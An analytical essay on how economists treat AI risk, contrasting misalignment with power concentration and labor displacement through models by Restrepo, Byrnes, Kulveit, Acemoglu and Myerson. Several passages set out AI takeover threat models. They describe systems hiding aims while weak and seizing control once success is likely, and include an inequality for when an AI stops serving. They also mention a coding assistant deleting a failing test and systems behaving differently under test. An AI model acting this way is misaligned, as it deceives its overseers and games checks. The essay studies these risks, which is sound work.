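# Economists on AI risk: did a focus on distribution and concentrated power miss misalignment, or model a different danger?

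## What the dispute is about

Economists and AI safety researchers both write about the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do, but they tend to start from different questions. A safety researcher usually asks which aims an AI system will have after training and whether its makers intended them. An economist usually asks who will own the system, who will earn income from it and who will lose work to it. Many safety researchers think economists have therefore missed the main danger. Some economists, and some safety researchers, answer that ownership is a danger in its own right, and that most people could lose their influence over the world to machines that do exactly what their owners tell them.

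Two texts from 2025 show how different the starting points are. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Byrnes (2025) argues that anyone who has seen a film about robots would respond to AGI with questions such as "What will their motives be?", but that economics courses train people out of asking, because students learn to classify AGI as "capital", alongside injection-molding machines. Two months later, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo finished *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on an economy in which AGI can do all valuable work. Restrepo (2025) writes at length about income, most of which goes to the owners of computing hardware, but does not discuss what goals the machines might have. The chapter cites Nick Bostrom's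 *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the fear of misaligned AI to a wide public, but only for its estimates of how much computing power might exist in the future.

### Terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its designers or users did not intend. For most purposes here, its opposite is intent alignment, which Christiano (2018) defined in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* as a system trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition covers motive, not competence, so an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. It also doesn't require the operator's aims to be good. A system with perfect intent alignment would help a hospital find patients and help a dictator find dissidents, and much of the dispute is about the second case.

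In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans against their will. Misalignment is the usual explanation for how this might happen, but each can occur without the other. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned, but nobody has lost control of anything important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that people might also lose control of AI without misalignment. Policy documents often use the broader phrase "loss of control". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They list loss of control under "malfunctions" and the effects of AI on jobs under "systemic risks".

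Power concentration here means a small group of people using AI to gain lasting control over others. Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, describes a small group amassing "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". Humans stay in charge in this scenario, and the danger is that very few of them do. Disempowerment is a broader term. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call people disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and think this could happen to humanity gradually, without any seizure of power. An AI takeover would disempower everyone, and extreme power concentration nearly everyone.

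Labor displacement means machines taking over work that employers used to pay people to do. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. The labor share and the wage can move in opposite directions. Suppose national income doubles from 100 to 200 while total wages rise from 60 to 72. Workers are then a fifth richer, but their share has dropped from 60% to 36%.

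### How economists represent a new technology

The textbook description of an economy, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies to AI, relates output to inputs. In symbols,

Y = A · F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other things people own), L is labor, and A is productivity, or how much the economy gets out of a given stock of both. Capital and labor are the traditional factors of production. In a competitive market each factor earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Take a common special case, Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1. One more worker adds (1−a) · Y/L. Multiply by the number of workers and the wage bill comes to (1−a) · Y, which makes the labor share 1−a. An American labor share of 60% corresponds to an a of 0.4, and the other 40% of income goes to the owners of capital.

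AI can enter this description as more K or as a higher A. In the special case neither changes the split between owners and workers, so economists who want to study displacement need a model in which machines can do what only people could do before. Restrepo's is a clean example. For every kind of work in the economy,

work done = human labor + (computing power used ÷ computing power needed per unit of work)

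AGI has arrived once the last term in the brackets is a finite number for every kind of work, so that enough computing power can replicate anything people do. Restrepo then lets computing power grow without limit. The economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, and in the simplest version output settles at

Y = c · (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is the amount of computing power it would take to replicate everyone's skills, and c is a constant. People and computers used to make each other more productive; now their contributions merely add up. A worker earns the value of the computing power that the worker saves, and the labor share is H ÷ (Q + H), which shrinks toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers the economy might one day run. Eight billion brains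 come to roughly 10²⁸, so on those numbers people would earn about one part in 10²⁶ of national income.

Workers would not necessarily be poorer after AGI than they are today. Restrepo argues that they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the market cannot pay them less in total, at least if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse as automation nears completion if there is a limit to how complex tasks can get. If there is no limit, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Growth forecasts vary as widely, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, calls them "radically assumption-sensitive".

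In nearly all these models, computing power assigned to a task completes that task. Restrepo's equation, for example, has a term for how much computing power a job needs but none for what the system doing the job is trying to achieve. This builds in the assumption that the system will obey, without an argument for it. If the work is sure to get done, the remaining question is who receives the proceeds, which is a large part of why economists who think hard about AGI end up writing about distribution.

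Economics has a theory for analyzing an untrustworthy machine, but it belongs to a different branch of the field from the growth models. In principal–agent theory, one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) who knows more and wants something else. The standard case is an employer and a manager. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains misalignment in these terms, with the operator as principal and the AI as agent. It also observes that much of the economic writing on AI treats the subject as labor economics.

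### Two tests

The claims that economists missed misalignment and that they were describing a different danger are answers to two separate questions, though they sound like rival answers to one. Each claim therefore needs its own test.

An omission is a blind spot if its author gives no argument for it, whether or not the argument would be right. Byrnes applies much the same standard in the discussion under his post. He objects to economists who have never considered the possibility of real AGI, but not to those who grant that it would have enormous consequences and do not expect it by some date. One commenter replied that economists leave out AGI staging coups because they do not expect machines with such abilities or inclinations, and that nobody is confusing AGI with inanimate equipment. That may well be true of many economists, but readers cannot evaluate reasons that an author does not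 state, so this test counts only stated reasons.

The test should also take an economist's subject into account. Omitting misalignment matters when an economist's conclusions about how AGI will turn out for humanity, or ranking of its dangers, depend on the machines obeying. An economist writing about payroll taxes doesn't need to discuss AI takeover.

A concern is a rival risk model if it includes a distinct cause, a path from that cause to grave harm, and predictions and remedies that differ from those of the misalignment account. In the misalignment account, training gives a system aims that nobody intended (the cause), and a capable system hides them while it is weak and acts on them when it is strong (the path). The prediction is that researchers will catch systems behaving differently when they are under test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. The remedies are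 better training methods and closer monitoring.

A worry about distribution counts as a rival to misalignment only if it involves an outcome as severe as misalignment would. "AI will increase inequality" does not qualify, because plenty of countries have become more unequal without most of their citizens losing all say in how things go. A stronger candidate is the claim that owners of AI will stop needing workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and will then have no reason to bargain with them. If that is right, disaster follows even if every system obeys its owner. This danger also calls for different remedies. Restrepo raises the option of treating computing power as a public resource and spreading the returns, but spreading the returns from a misaligned system would not make it safer.

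An economist can model a different catastrophe and still overlook misalignment. Someone might work out in detail how a few firms could come to dominate everyone else, but never explain why those firms can rely on their machines to serve them. It is also possible to address misalignment without modeling another catastrophe, as an economist would by explaining carefully why current methods will not produce systems capable of a takeover and then worrying only about wages in call centers.

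The two accounts are also compatible. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* starts by supposing that researchers have solved alignment, and argues that obedient AI then "lends immense power to those controlling it". That argument doesn't make misalignment less likely. A company could use obedient systems to gather power for ten years and then lose control of their successor. Evidence for one danger is therefore little evidence against the other, although people on both sides sometimes argue as if it were.

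### Three groups of economists

Complaints about "economists" tend to run together people who disagree with one another about almost everything that matters here.

Some economists expect only modest advances in AI. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has also written at length about who controls the technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Economists with this outlook rarely discuss AI takeover because they don't expect systems capable of attempting it. If they say so, they have given a reason for the omission, and their disagreement with safety researchers is about what AI will be able to do. Economists also disagree with each other about this. Bengio and colleagues report that some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment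 and wages.

Other economists, including Restrepo and Korinek and Suh, model AGI and assume that it is obedient. So does much of a conference volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that they told contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" exists. Contributors who start from that assumption cannot justify leaving out the machines' motives, as Acemoglu could, by arguing that the machines will be too weak to matter. The last of the volume's sixteen studies is about existential risk, and most of the others deal with innovation, market power, jobs, information and taxes. The charge of a blind spot is most serious against work of this kind.

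A smaller number of economists include misalignment in their analysis. Charles Jones of Stanford is the best known. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) weighs faster growth against the chance that a superintelligence misaligned with human values causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024) recommends more public funding for safety research. Other economists, working in the principal–agent tradition, study when users benefit from consulting an AI adviser that may not share their goals.

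Papers fit these groups more reliably than people do. In the abstract of a more recent essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes the danger as a bad actor who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and the AI does as it is told. Anton Korinek, whose model with Suh is entirely about wages and automation, also helped write the field's research program, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, in which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges", along with income distribution and decision-making power.

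## The charge that economics left out misaligned AI

In a 2021 *Washington Post* article, Daron Acemoglu told readers to be afraid of AI, though "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He named prominent people who had warned about superintelligence, including Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, then turned to the harms existing software was causing. MIT News summarizes these as effects on the labor market, criminal justice and democratic debate. Acemoglu considered the effect on jobs the most ominous, and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

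Acemoglu had asked readers to worry about AI's present harms instead of a speculative future danger. The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, replied that present harms are no argument against future ones. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. Alexander also doubted the present harms. Acemoglu's main evidence on jobs was a study he had co-written. It found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for other work, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

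Alexander's other objection was that superintelligence is a different kind of danger. Most complaints about today's AI, he argued, are that a useful technology makes everyone more efficient, including people who do evil, just as electricity probably powers the cameras and prison fences of a police state. A superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor, whose ethics we have only partial control over". Acemoglu wanted society and government to oversee how people use AI, but that does little about an AI that acts for itself.

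Alexander went slightly too far in saying that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu did write that progress had been confined to narrow tasks and that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. That was a fair reason given the systems of 2021, but it could excuse the omission only while it remained true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, reports an interview in which Acemoglu says people must have their heads in the sand to think that AI merely strings plausible words together, and admires its mathematical proofs. He still finds the models unreliable enough to need "babysitting", and the catastrophe he describes is that more than half the population is jobless and liberal democracy fails. He has largely withdrawn his old reason for setting superintelligence aside, and he does not give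 a new one in the interview.

### Four habits of thought

Alexander suspected that Acemoglu wasn't interested in superintelligence. Byrnes instead blames economists' training, particularly four ideas that work well for most other purposes: dividing inputs into labor and capital, expecting markets to settle at an equilibrium, measuring change by GDP, and using trade as the model of how parties deal with each other.

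The words "labor" and "capital" mark a superficial difference between human bodies and everything else, but economists also expect the two to behave differently. They expect workers to learn new jobs, start companies and have plans of their own, and capital to sit idle until somebody uses it. Factories would make AGI and its robots, as they make capital, but AGI could start and run a company or learn a new skill without help, as workers do. The economist Jakub Growiec agreed in the comments and proposed dividing inputs into hardware that does physical work and software that processes information. This division is better for studying growth because it puts human brains and AI in the same category, but it does not by itself address whose purposes the software serves.

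Byrnes makes his argument about equilibrium more fully in an earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025). Economists know that extra workers do not permanently lower wages, because people find new things for them to do, and that extra demand for a manufactured product does not permanently raise its price. If everyone suddenly wants four times as many socks, socks become expensive for a few months, until manufacturers build more sock factories. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If its price is high, firms rush to make more of it; if its price is low, AGI entrepreneurs rush to find new uses for it. Supply and demand both keep growing, and Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Most economists treat such growth as absurd, but Byrnes thinks they can do so only by forgetting one of these two principles.

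Several commenters thought this was unfair to economists. A market is in equilibrium whenever supply matches demand at the current price, even if both double the next month, and economists have plenty of models in which everything grows. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the process down. Another commenter observed that the first principle concerns a chip's price relative to what the chip can earn, while the second concerns its price relative to the size of the whole economy, so both can hold in an exploding economy. These objections weaken the claim that there is no equilibrium more than they weaken the forecast of very fast growth. Neither the claim nor the forecast has much to do with misalignment. Byrnes has to assume free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover to make the argument, and calls those assumptions "highly dubious".

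The complaint about GDP is that the world could change beyond recognition while GDP grew quite slowly, for instance if a new technology were very cheap and regulation kept everything else expensive. A commenter replied that a technology able to transform most industries would eventually show up in real GDP, which seems right. A stranger difficulty is that GDP depends on whom statisticians regard as a consumer. In a discussion of who would buy what AGI produces, Byrnes pointed out that the food a slaveholder gave to slaves presumably counted as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the same people became indentured servants and ate the same meals, the food would count as consumption and GDP would jump. GDP also doesn't measure whether spending does people any good. A vast factory complex that AI systems built for their own purposes would count as investment, as a hospital would.

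Byrnes calls the habit of thinking in terms of trade the most important of the four. Introductory economics proves that two parties do better by trading than by keeping to themselves. But a strong party has a third option, which Byrnes describes as "killing people and taking their stuff". Suppose that people own things worth 100 to an AI system and that trading with them would bring it 30. If the system would lose 90 in fighting and damage by seizing everything, it would net 10, so trade is better. If it would lose only 20, it would net 80, so seizure is better. The gains from trade are the same in both cases, but people are less able to defend themselves in the second.

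An economist who corrected the other three habits could still predict an economy that grows enormously fast, doesn't fit the usual categories and makes everybody rich. Whether the economist also predicts that people survive to benefit depends on the assumption about trade. That assumption is also the only one of the four that makes the AI's motives matter, because a system that could profit by robbing everyone may or may not want to. Byrnes says the history of colonialism and slavery prompts ordinary people to ask who will have the hard power, and whether a machine that is friendly while it is weak will stay friendly.

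Economists have studied robbery in other contexts. Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on how institutions form and shape prosperity, and much of that subject concerns who can take what from whom. The charge is more plausible if it is limited to economists' work on AI, because there they mostly use models of growth and automation, in which theft does not occur.

### AI in a production function

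How little room such a model has for motives is easy to demonstrate with the textbook equation,

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

If AI counts as capital, then K = M + Q, where M is ordinary buildings and machines and Q is AI. With a = 0.4, A = 1, and 100 units each of capital and labor, output is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Adding AI until there are 3,200 units of capital raises output to 400, of which workers get 240 and owners 160.

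Suppose next that the AI systems in this economy all intend to overthrow their owners at the first opportunity. No term in the equation represents their intentions, so A, M, Q and L stay the same, output is still 400, and the owners still collect 160. One more unit of AI always adds a · Y/K to output, which is positive whatever the AI is like.

Representing misalignment by lowering A, or by counting only the part of Q that does useful work, treats a disobedient system as an inefficient one. The equation gives the same result whether half the AI has broken down or is secretly working on its own projects, although only in the second case could that half be accumulating anything.

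Treating AI as labor instead of capital doesn't bring misalignment into the model either, though it matters a great deal for growth. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham 2026) is a draft by an economist who had worked on AI for two years and admits to never having asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. It starts with 100 million AI workers and doubles them every year. With a labor share of two-thirds, an economy whose workforce doubles annually grows by almost 60% a year, even without new capital. (The draft puts this growth at a third, which is too low.) Cunningham concludes that standard models "go bananas" when AGI is added as labor. But labor in these models is a quantity of work, just as capital is a quantity of equipment, and neither includes an intention.

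The equation has never had a term for what human workers want either, or for strikes, embezzlement or revolutions. Economists study wage bargaining and political conflict with other models, and they never concluded from the missing term that workers are obedient. The omission becomes a mistake only when an economist uses the equation to predict how humanity will fare and nobody brings in the other models.

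At a minimum, an economist would have to add something the AI wants, a choice it can make, and its chance of getting away with it. Let b be the value to the AI, by its own standards, of continuing to serve its owner. Let W be the value of seizing control, and p(Q) the chance that an attempt succeeds, which rises with the amount of AI in the world. A failed attempt is worth nothing to it. The AI then goes on serving as long as

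p(Q) · W ≤ b

If W is 100 and b is 20, the AI serves until its chance of success passes 20%, and then it stops. For an AI that wants only what its owner wants, W is zero, so it never stops serving. Until the first AI stops, both do the same work, so an economist with perfect data on output, capital and wages could not tell them apart. A fuller model would also need to specify what owners can observe about their systems and who holds the capital after an attempt. The inequality also assumes that the AI has stable aims and plans ahead, which is a substantial claim that economics can't settle.

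### Assumptions nobody states

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, broadened the complaint in a February 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. Kulveit argues that an economic model reduces a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually correct, in Kulveit's view, but the hard part is choosing what to keep, and economists made those choices for an economy of human beings. Four of the resulting assumptions are especially relevant to AGI.

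Most economic models assume that only people consume. Firms seek profits, but the profits go to human owners, who spend them on things they want, so economists can treat more output as good for people. If AI systems held capital and spent it on their own goals, that spending would also be consumption, and total consumption could rise for decades while people's share of it shrank.

Economic models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares adults dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new, and she tends to adopt their religion and country. Her parents mostly have her interests at heart, and the law restricts what other adults may do. An economist who infers what is good for people from what they buy has to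 assume that the seller did not create the wish to buy.

Kulveit notes that, in practice, owning property often means that a government or company keeps a database row with the owner's name on it. The row has value because a state has the means of violence, can see what is going on and is willing to act. An economist who writes "assume well-defined property rights" is therefore assuming a lot about who will hold power after AGI. This is the same gap Byrnes found in trade theory, since secure property is what deters robbery.

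Finally, theories of competition assume that competitors can be counted. AI systems can copy themselves, split and perhaps merge, so it is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model are a thousand rivals or a single firm. If the copies act as one, competition among them will not protect anyone. A commenter added that most models assume something close to perfect competition, although AI seems more likely than earlier technologies to concentrate market power, particularly in hardware.

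In Kulveit's view, an economist can either widen the analysis to include government, violence and military technology wherever the argument leads there, or study one mechanism in isolation and state clearly where the model stops applying. Problems arise when readers take the narrow work for a forecast. Hardly any economist claims to have considered everything, but the summaries and tweets that most people see leave out the paper's qualifications. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* advises researchers to ask which risk a project addresses and how, which is compatible with Kulveit's view.

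To show how much hidden assumptions can weaken an analysis, Kulveit imagines one that depends on ten of them, each with a 60% chance of being right. If any one is wrong, the conclusion could flip. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives about a 0.6% chance that all the assumptions are right.

That multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and these probably aren't. If AI systems reliably do what people want, then secure property, human consumers and unmanipulated preferences all become more likely together. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AGI well, and that each of the ten assumptions has a 95% chance of holding if it does and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Each assumption is then 60% likely overall, as in Kulveit's example, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30%, roughly fifty times what multiplication gives. Assumptions can also conflict,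 which lowers the figure. Kulveit gives the example of economists who count on comparative advantage to keep people in work while assuming that anyone can run another copy of an AI. If we know only that each of ten assumptions is 60% likely, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

So 0.6% is better read as a warning than as an estimate. The warning holds up reasonably well, because readers would want to know if a forecast had only a 30% chance of being applicable. Kulveit gives much lower odds for two actual works, about one in a thousand for the assumptions in Acemoglu's 2024 paper on growth and about one in a hundred for those in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on wealth after AGI. These are personal judgments, and Kulveit does not derive them.

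### How economists and others replied

One commenter on Byrnes's post said that economists doubt AGI's abilities and do not confuse it with inanimate equipment. The commenter pointed to Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Byrnes criticizes, who had explicitly declined to classify AI as simply more labor, more capital or higher productivity and called it "some of each". Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence is plausible in the next decade or so.

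Byrnes does not think the expected date of superintelligence can explain the omission. People who write about climate change routinely discuss 2050 and 2100, and anyone who expected superintelligence within fifty years would have a view of the future dominated by it. Byrnes thinks many economists are so sure that nothing like AGI happens in real economies that they treat its consequences as proof that the premise is absurd. He wants economists who do have a forecast to state it. Acemoglu's 2024 paper assumes that no fundamentally new AI techniques will matter within ten years. That may turn out to be true, but Byrnes thinks such an important assumption belongs in the first sentence.

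*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a large survey of academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. According to its published summary, the economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, so doubts about capability are certainly part of the explanation. But many experts evidently expect a fairly normal economy even if AI does surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then. In that case, they expected growth of about 4% a year, compared with 2.5% in their ordinary forecast, and 55% of adults still in the labor force in 2050, down from 62%. Their disagreements with one another came mainly from different beliefs about economic effects.

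Cunningham also noticed that the tenth-percentile growth forecasts appear to be higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the ordinary one. Some people had explained the modest growth forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise or lower GDP, and that the two possibilities roughly cancel. If that were right, the tenth-percentile forecasts should be lower under rapid progress. The pattern suggests that catastrophe did not figure much in the answers, but a respondent who put its chance at 5% would have had no reason to lower a tenth percentile. A question about GDP is also a poor way to find out whether respondents expect to survive.

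Some commenters asked why Byrnes had singled out economists when most of academia holds the same view. Byrnes largely conceded the point, saying that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken and that military people tend to see AGI as one more weapon. This weakens the claim that studying economics causes the error. Byrnes bases that claim mostly on conversations with economists and on reading their work. A commenter who is an economist also reported that colleagues grasp the possible consequences less readily than people picked at random. Nobody in the discussion had compared economists before and after their training.

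Economists who want to correct this shared omission still describe it as one. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave a speech, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), that aimed to bring extinction risk "further into economists' field of vision". In a comment under Kulveit's essay, Growiec wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks, so economists can publish small modifications of existing work much more easily than papers that question its foundations. Journals may therefore underrepresent what economists privately believe about misalignment. Some economists have modeled it anyway, and Kulveit regards Anton Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids the mistake.

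The most substantial reply to Kulveit came from a commenter who asked which conclusions fail. The commenter noted that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a labor share that falls toward zero, do not seem to depend on who consumes the output or how people form their preferences. This is largely correct, since output would still grow and wages would still be a negligible part of it if AI systems took over the economy and kept building. Kulveit's criticism does apply to other conclusions, such as that people will be richer, that owners will enjoy their returns, or that a tax on capital will be enough to share the proceeds. These all require that the income from AI goes to people and that governments can still tax whoever has it.

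The same commenter thought Kulveit's objections to Trammell's essay came down to two: AI might be misaligned, and the institutions of law, democracy and markets might break down. The commenter agreed that Trammell should say the essay assumes neither will happen, but saw no need for a list of ten assumptions. If two assumptions are independent and each is 60% likely, the chance that both hold is 36%.

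Kulveit answered that this summary leaves out the question of whom an AI is aligned to. A wealthy philanthropist might set up a foundation to advance science and put AI systems in charge of it because human trustees would be less reliable. As the founder asked, the systems make discoveries, keep the intellectual property and reinvest the income, and they carry on even if the founder later has second thoughts. No person receives any of the money or has a say in how the foundation uses it. If enough of the world's capital ended up in arrangements like this, people could own almost none of it even if every AI followed its instructions.

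## The reply that the danger lies in who controls AI

If a foundation's AI trustees kept all its money, they would shut people out even though nobody had wanted that. Obedient AI could also serve someone who does want to shut people out, and Acemoglu thinks safety researchers should have been worrying about this all along. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an op-ed reprinted by the Oman Observer (2024), Acemoglu (2024) supposes for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive and concludes that the debate would still be focused on the wrong problem.

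He had expressed part of this view earlier. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) complained that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous machines outperform people, tends to concentrate power and decision-making "in an engineering elite". The 2024 article starts from the more general claim that people can use any technology for good or ill, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which rules they have to follow. Acemoglu's example is the driver who used his car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. No amount of research on car safety would have prevented that, because the car did what its driver wanted.

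### Corporation X

Acemoglu's argument has six steps.

1. Let T be the date on which somebody invents AGI, say 2040. Until then, AI systems do not act on their own. If they start to do so before AGI exists, let that earlier day be T.
2. One year before T, AI is already very capable, because it is on the cusp of superintelligence.
3. Since the systems do not act on their own, people must be in control of them, whether through a government, a consortium or a company. Call these people Corporation X.
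4. Corporation X can use its AI for any purpose, including destroying democracy and enslaving people. Guardrails against malicious users do not help, because the company can still use its own technology however it likes.
5. Even if Corporation X has no such intention, its aims will not match those of democracy exactly, so democracy may suffer as a side effect.
6. The harm that people fear from AGI could therefore happen before AGI, and aligning AGI would not make anyone safe.

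The side effect in step 5 might come from inequality. Democracy may stop working properly once inequality passes some threshold, but Corporation X would keep enriching its shareholders. Acemoglu compares this to the damage he thinks social media has done. He also rejects the idea that a second company would keep the first in check, since competition might make both more ruthless. He wants stronger institutions to rein in technology companies and more civic action to hold governments accountable for their use of AI. He calls this challenge "quite separate and distinct" from alignment.

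### How much the argument proves

Acemoglu is right that alignment would not be sufficient, since intent alignment does not limit what the operator may want. This holds before and after AGI, and it does not depend on T.

Alignment could still be necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Corporation X has a 30% chance of ending democracy before T, and that if it doesn't, misaligned systems have a 20% chance of taking over afterwards. The chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Solving alignment would raise it to 70%, and perfect political institutions would raise it to 80%. To show that safety research is a distraction, Acemoglu would need the risk of a misaligned takeover to be close to zero.

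He does believe something like that. He writes that AGI "seems highly unlikely", and that it is false to think of AI systems as having personalities of their own. So he didn't overlook misalignment; he gave reasons for setting it aside, but he offers little support for either. The argument about Corporation X can't support them, because it starts by assuming that AGI arrives. He also calls human misuse of weaker AI "the most immediate danger". It may well be, but if researchers need ten years to learn how to align AGI, they can't wait to start until the more immediate danger has been dealt with.

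The claim that people will control AI until T sounds like a forecast, but Acemoglu has made it true by definition. In his setup,

T = the date of AGI or the date when AI starts acting on its own, whichever is earlier

A year before T, people are in charge by definition, because no AI system acts on its own yet. This definition creates a problem for step 2. If AGI arrives in 2040 but systems start acting on their own in 2030, then T is 2030, and Corporation X has to enslave people with the AI of 2029, eleven years before AGI. Steps 2 and 3 are both true only if AI nearly reaches superintelligence while it is still a tool. That is an empirical prediction, and it needs evidence about how AI systems behave.

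Acemoglu's economic views make the prediction more important. He told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". If much weaker AI cannot transform an economy, a company that owned it would probably struggle to subdue a country. But weak AI can still help a government that already has power. According to GeekWire, "AI-tocracy", a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found that local unrest in China led officials to buy facial-recognition AI and that these purchases suppressed later unrest.

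Acting on one's own also doesn't mean being out of control. An assistant can plan and carry out a month's work unsupervised and still be working for an employer. If alignment succeeds, Corporation X remains in charge after T and has far more capable systems than before, but if alignment fails, Corporation X loses control along with everyone else. Acemoglu's argument would have been better if he had dropped T and started from AGI that obeys its owner.

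The largest gap is in step 4. Owning remarkable software does not by itself let a company rule anyone. Its employees can resign or talk to journalists, and it operates under a state with courts, police and an army. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, a supply-chain risk to national security. According to *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance that is critical of the government, Anthropic had objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and wanted to keep the technical means to restrain such uses. The case shows that companies cannot always decide how governments treat them, but it gives little reassurance about governments, which could themselves take the role of Corporation X.

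Some founders of AI companies considered the possibility of a dictator early on. Andy Hall, in Reason (2026), recalls a 2017 memo to Elon Musk in which his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against a structure for the organization that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

### Larger organizations, fewer people in charge

Power could also become concentrated without anybody trying to seize it. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) begins with a division that became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes "networkers", who could do their jobs from home over the internet, from "caretakers", who had to go out because they were responsible for something local. The networkers included many of the well-paid people who guide decisions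 in large organizations.

Networkers fared better in the pandemic, but Myerson thinks AI threatens their jobs in particular. A networker receives text, data and images, applies knowledge and experience to them, and sends out new text, data and images to guide other people. If developers have enough records of how experts respond to such material, they can train AI on those records, so in principle AI could replace anyone who can work remotely.

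In the nineteenth century, motors replaced human muscles, but electricity carried information over long distances, which made human brains more useful. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people processed information for large organizations, and Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could instead move people out of this work and back into caretaking. It would also make administration cheaper, and he expects organizations to grow larger while fewer people direct them.

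If a manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 front-line workers needs 1,000 supervisors, 100 managers above them, 10 above those and a chief executive, or 1,111 people in all. If AI does enough of the work for each manager to supervise a hundred, the company needs only 101. About nine in ten of the managers could lose their jobs, or the same 1,111 people could run eleven such companies. Either way, an order from the chief executive would pass through one layer of managers instead of three, so fewer people would be in a position to object to it.

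Myerson fears that concentrated power will undermine political institutions unless people reinforce their "local foundations". He explained these foundations a few months earlier in *How to Defend Democracy in America* (2026), which is not about AI. He argues that constitutional limits restrain a national leader if the leader would lose the trust of essential supporters by breaking them. Those supporters will object only if they benefit when parties compete for their votes. In the United States, they benefit through locally elected members of Congress, who bring local concerns into national decisions, and through state and local governments that still answer to local majorities when the national government doesn't. Myerson already sees signs of decay. Twelve states have no Democrat in the 119th Congress and eight have no Republican, which gives many voters the impression that only one party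 is listening to them.

AI could plausibly make this worse. Local politics needs capable people in every district who will run for office, organize a party branch and question officials. If companies and government departments make more decisions at a distant headquarters, other districts will have fewer such people, and those people will have less to decide. Myerson's historical claim about the middle class is tentative. Oil states and the aftermath of voting reforms provide better evidence of whether people keep political power when rulers don't need their work.

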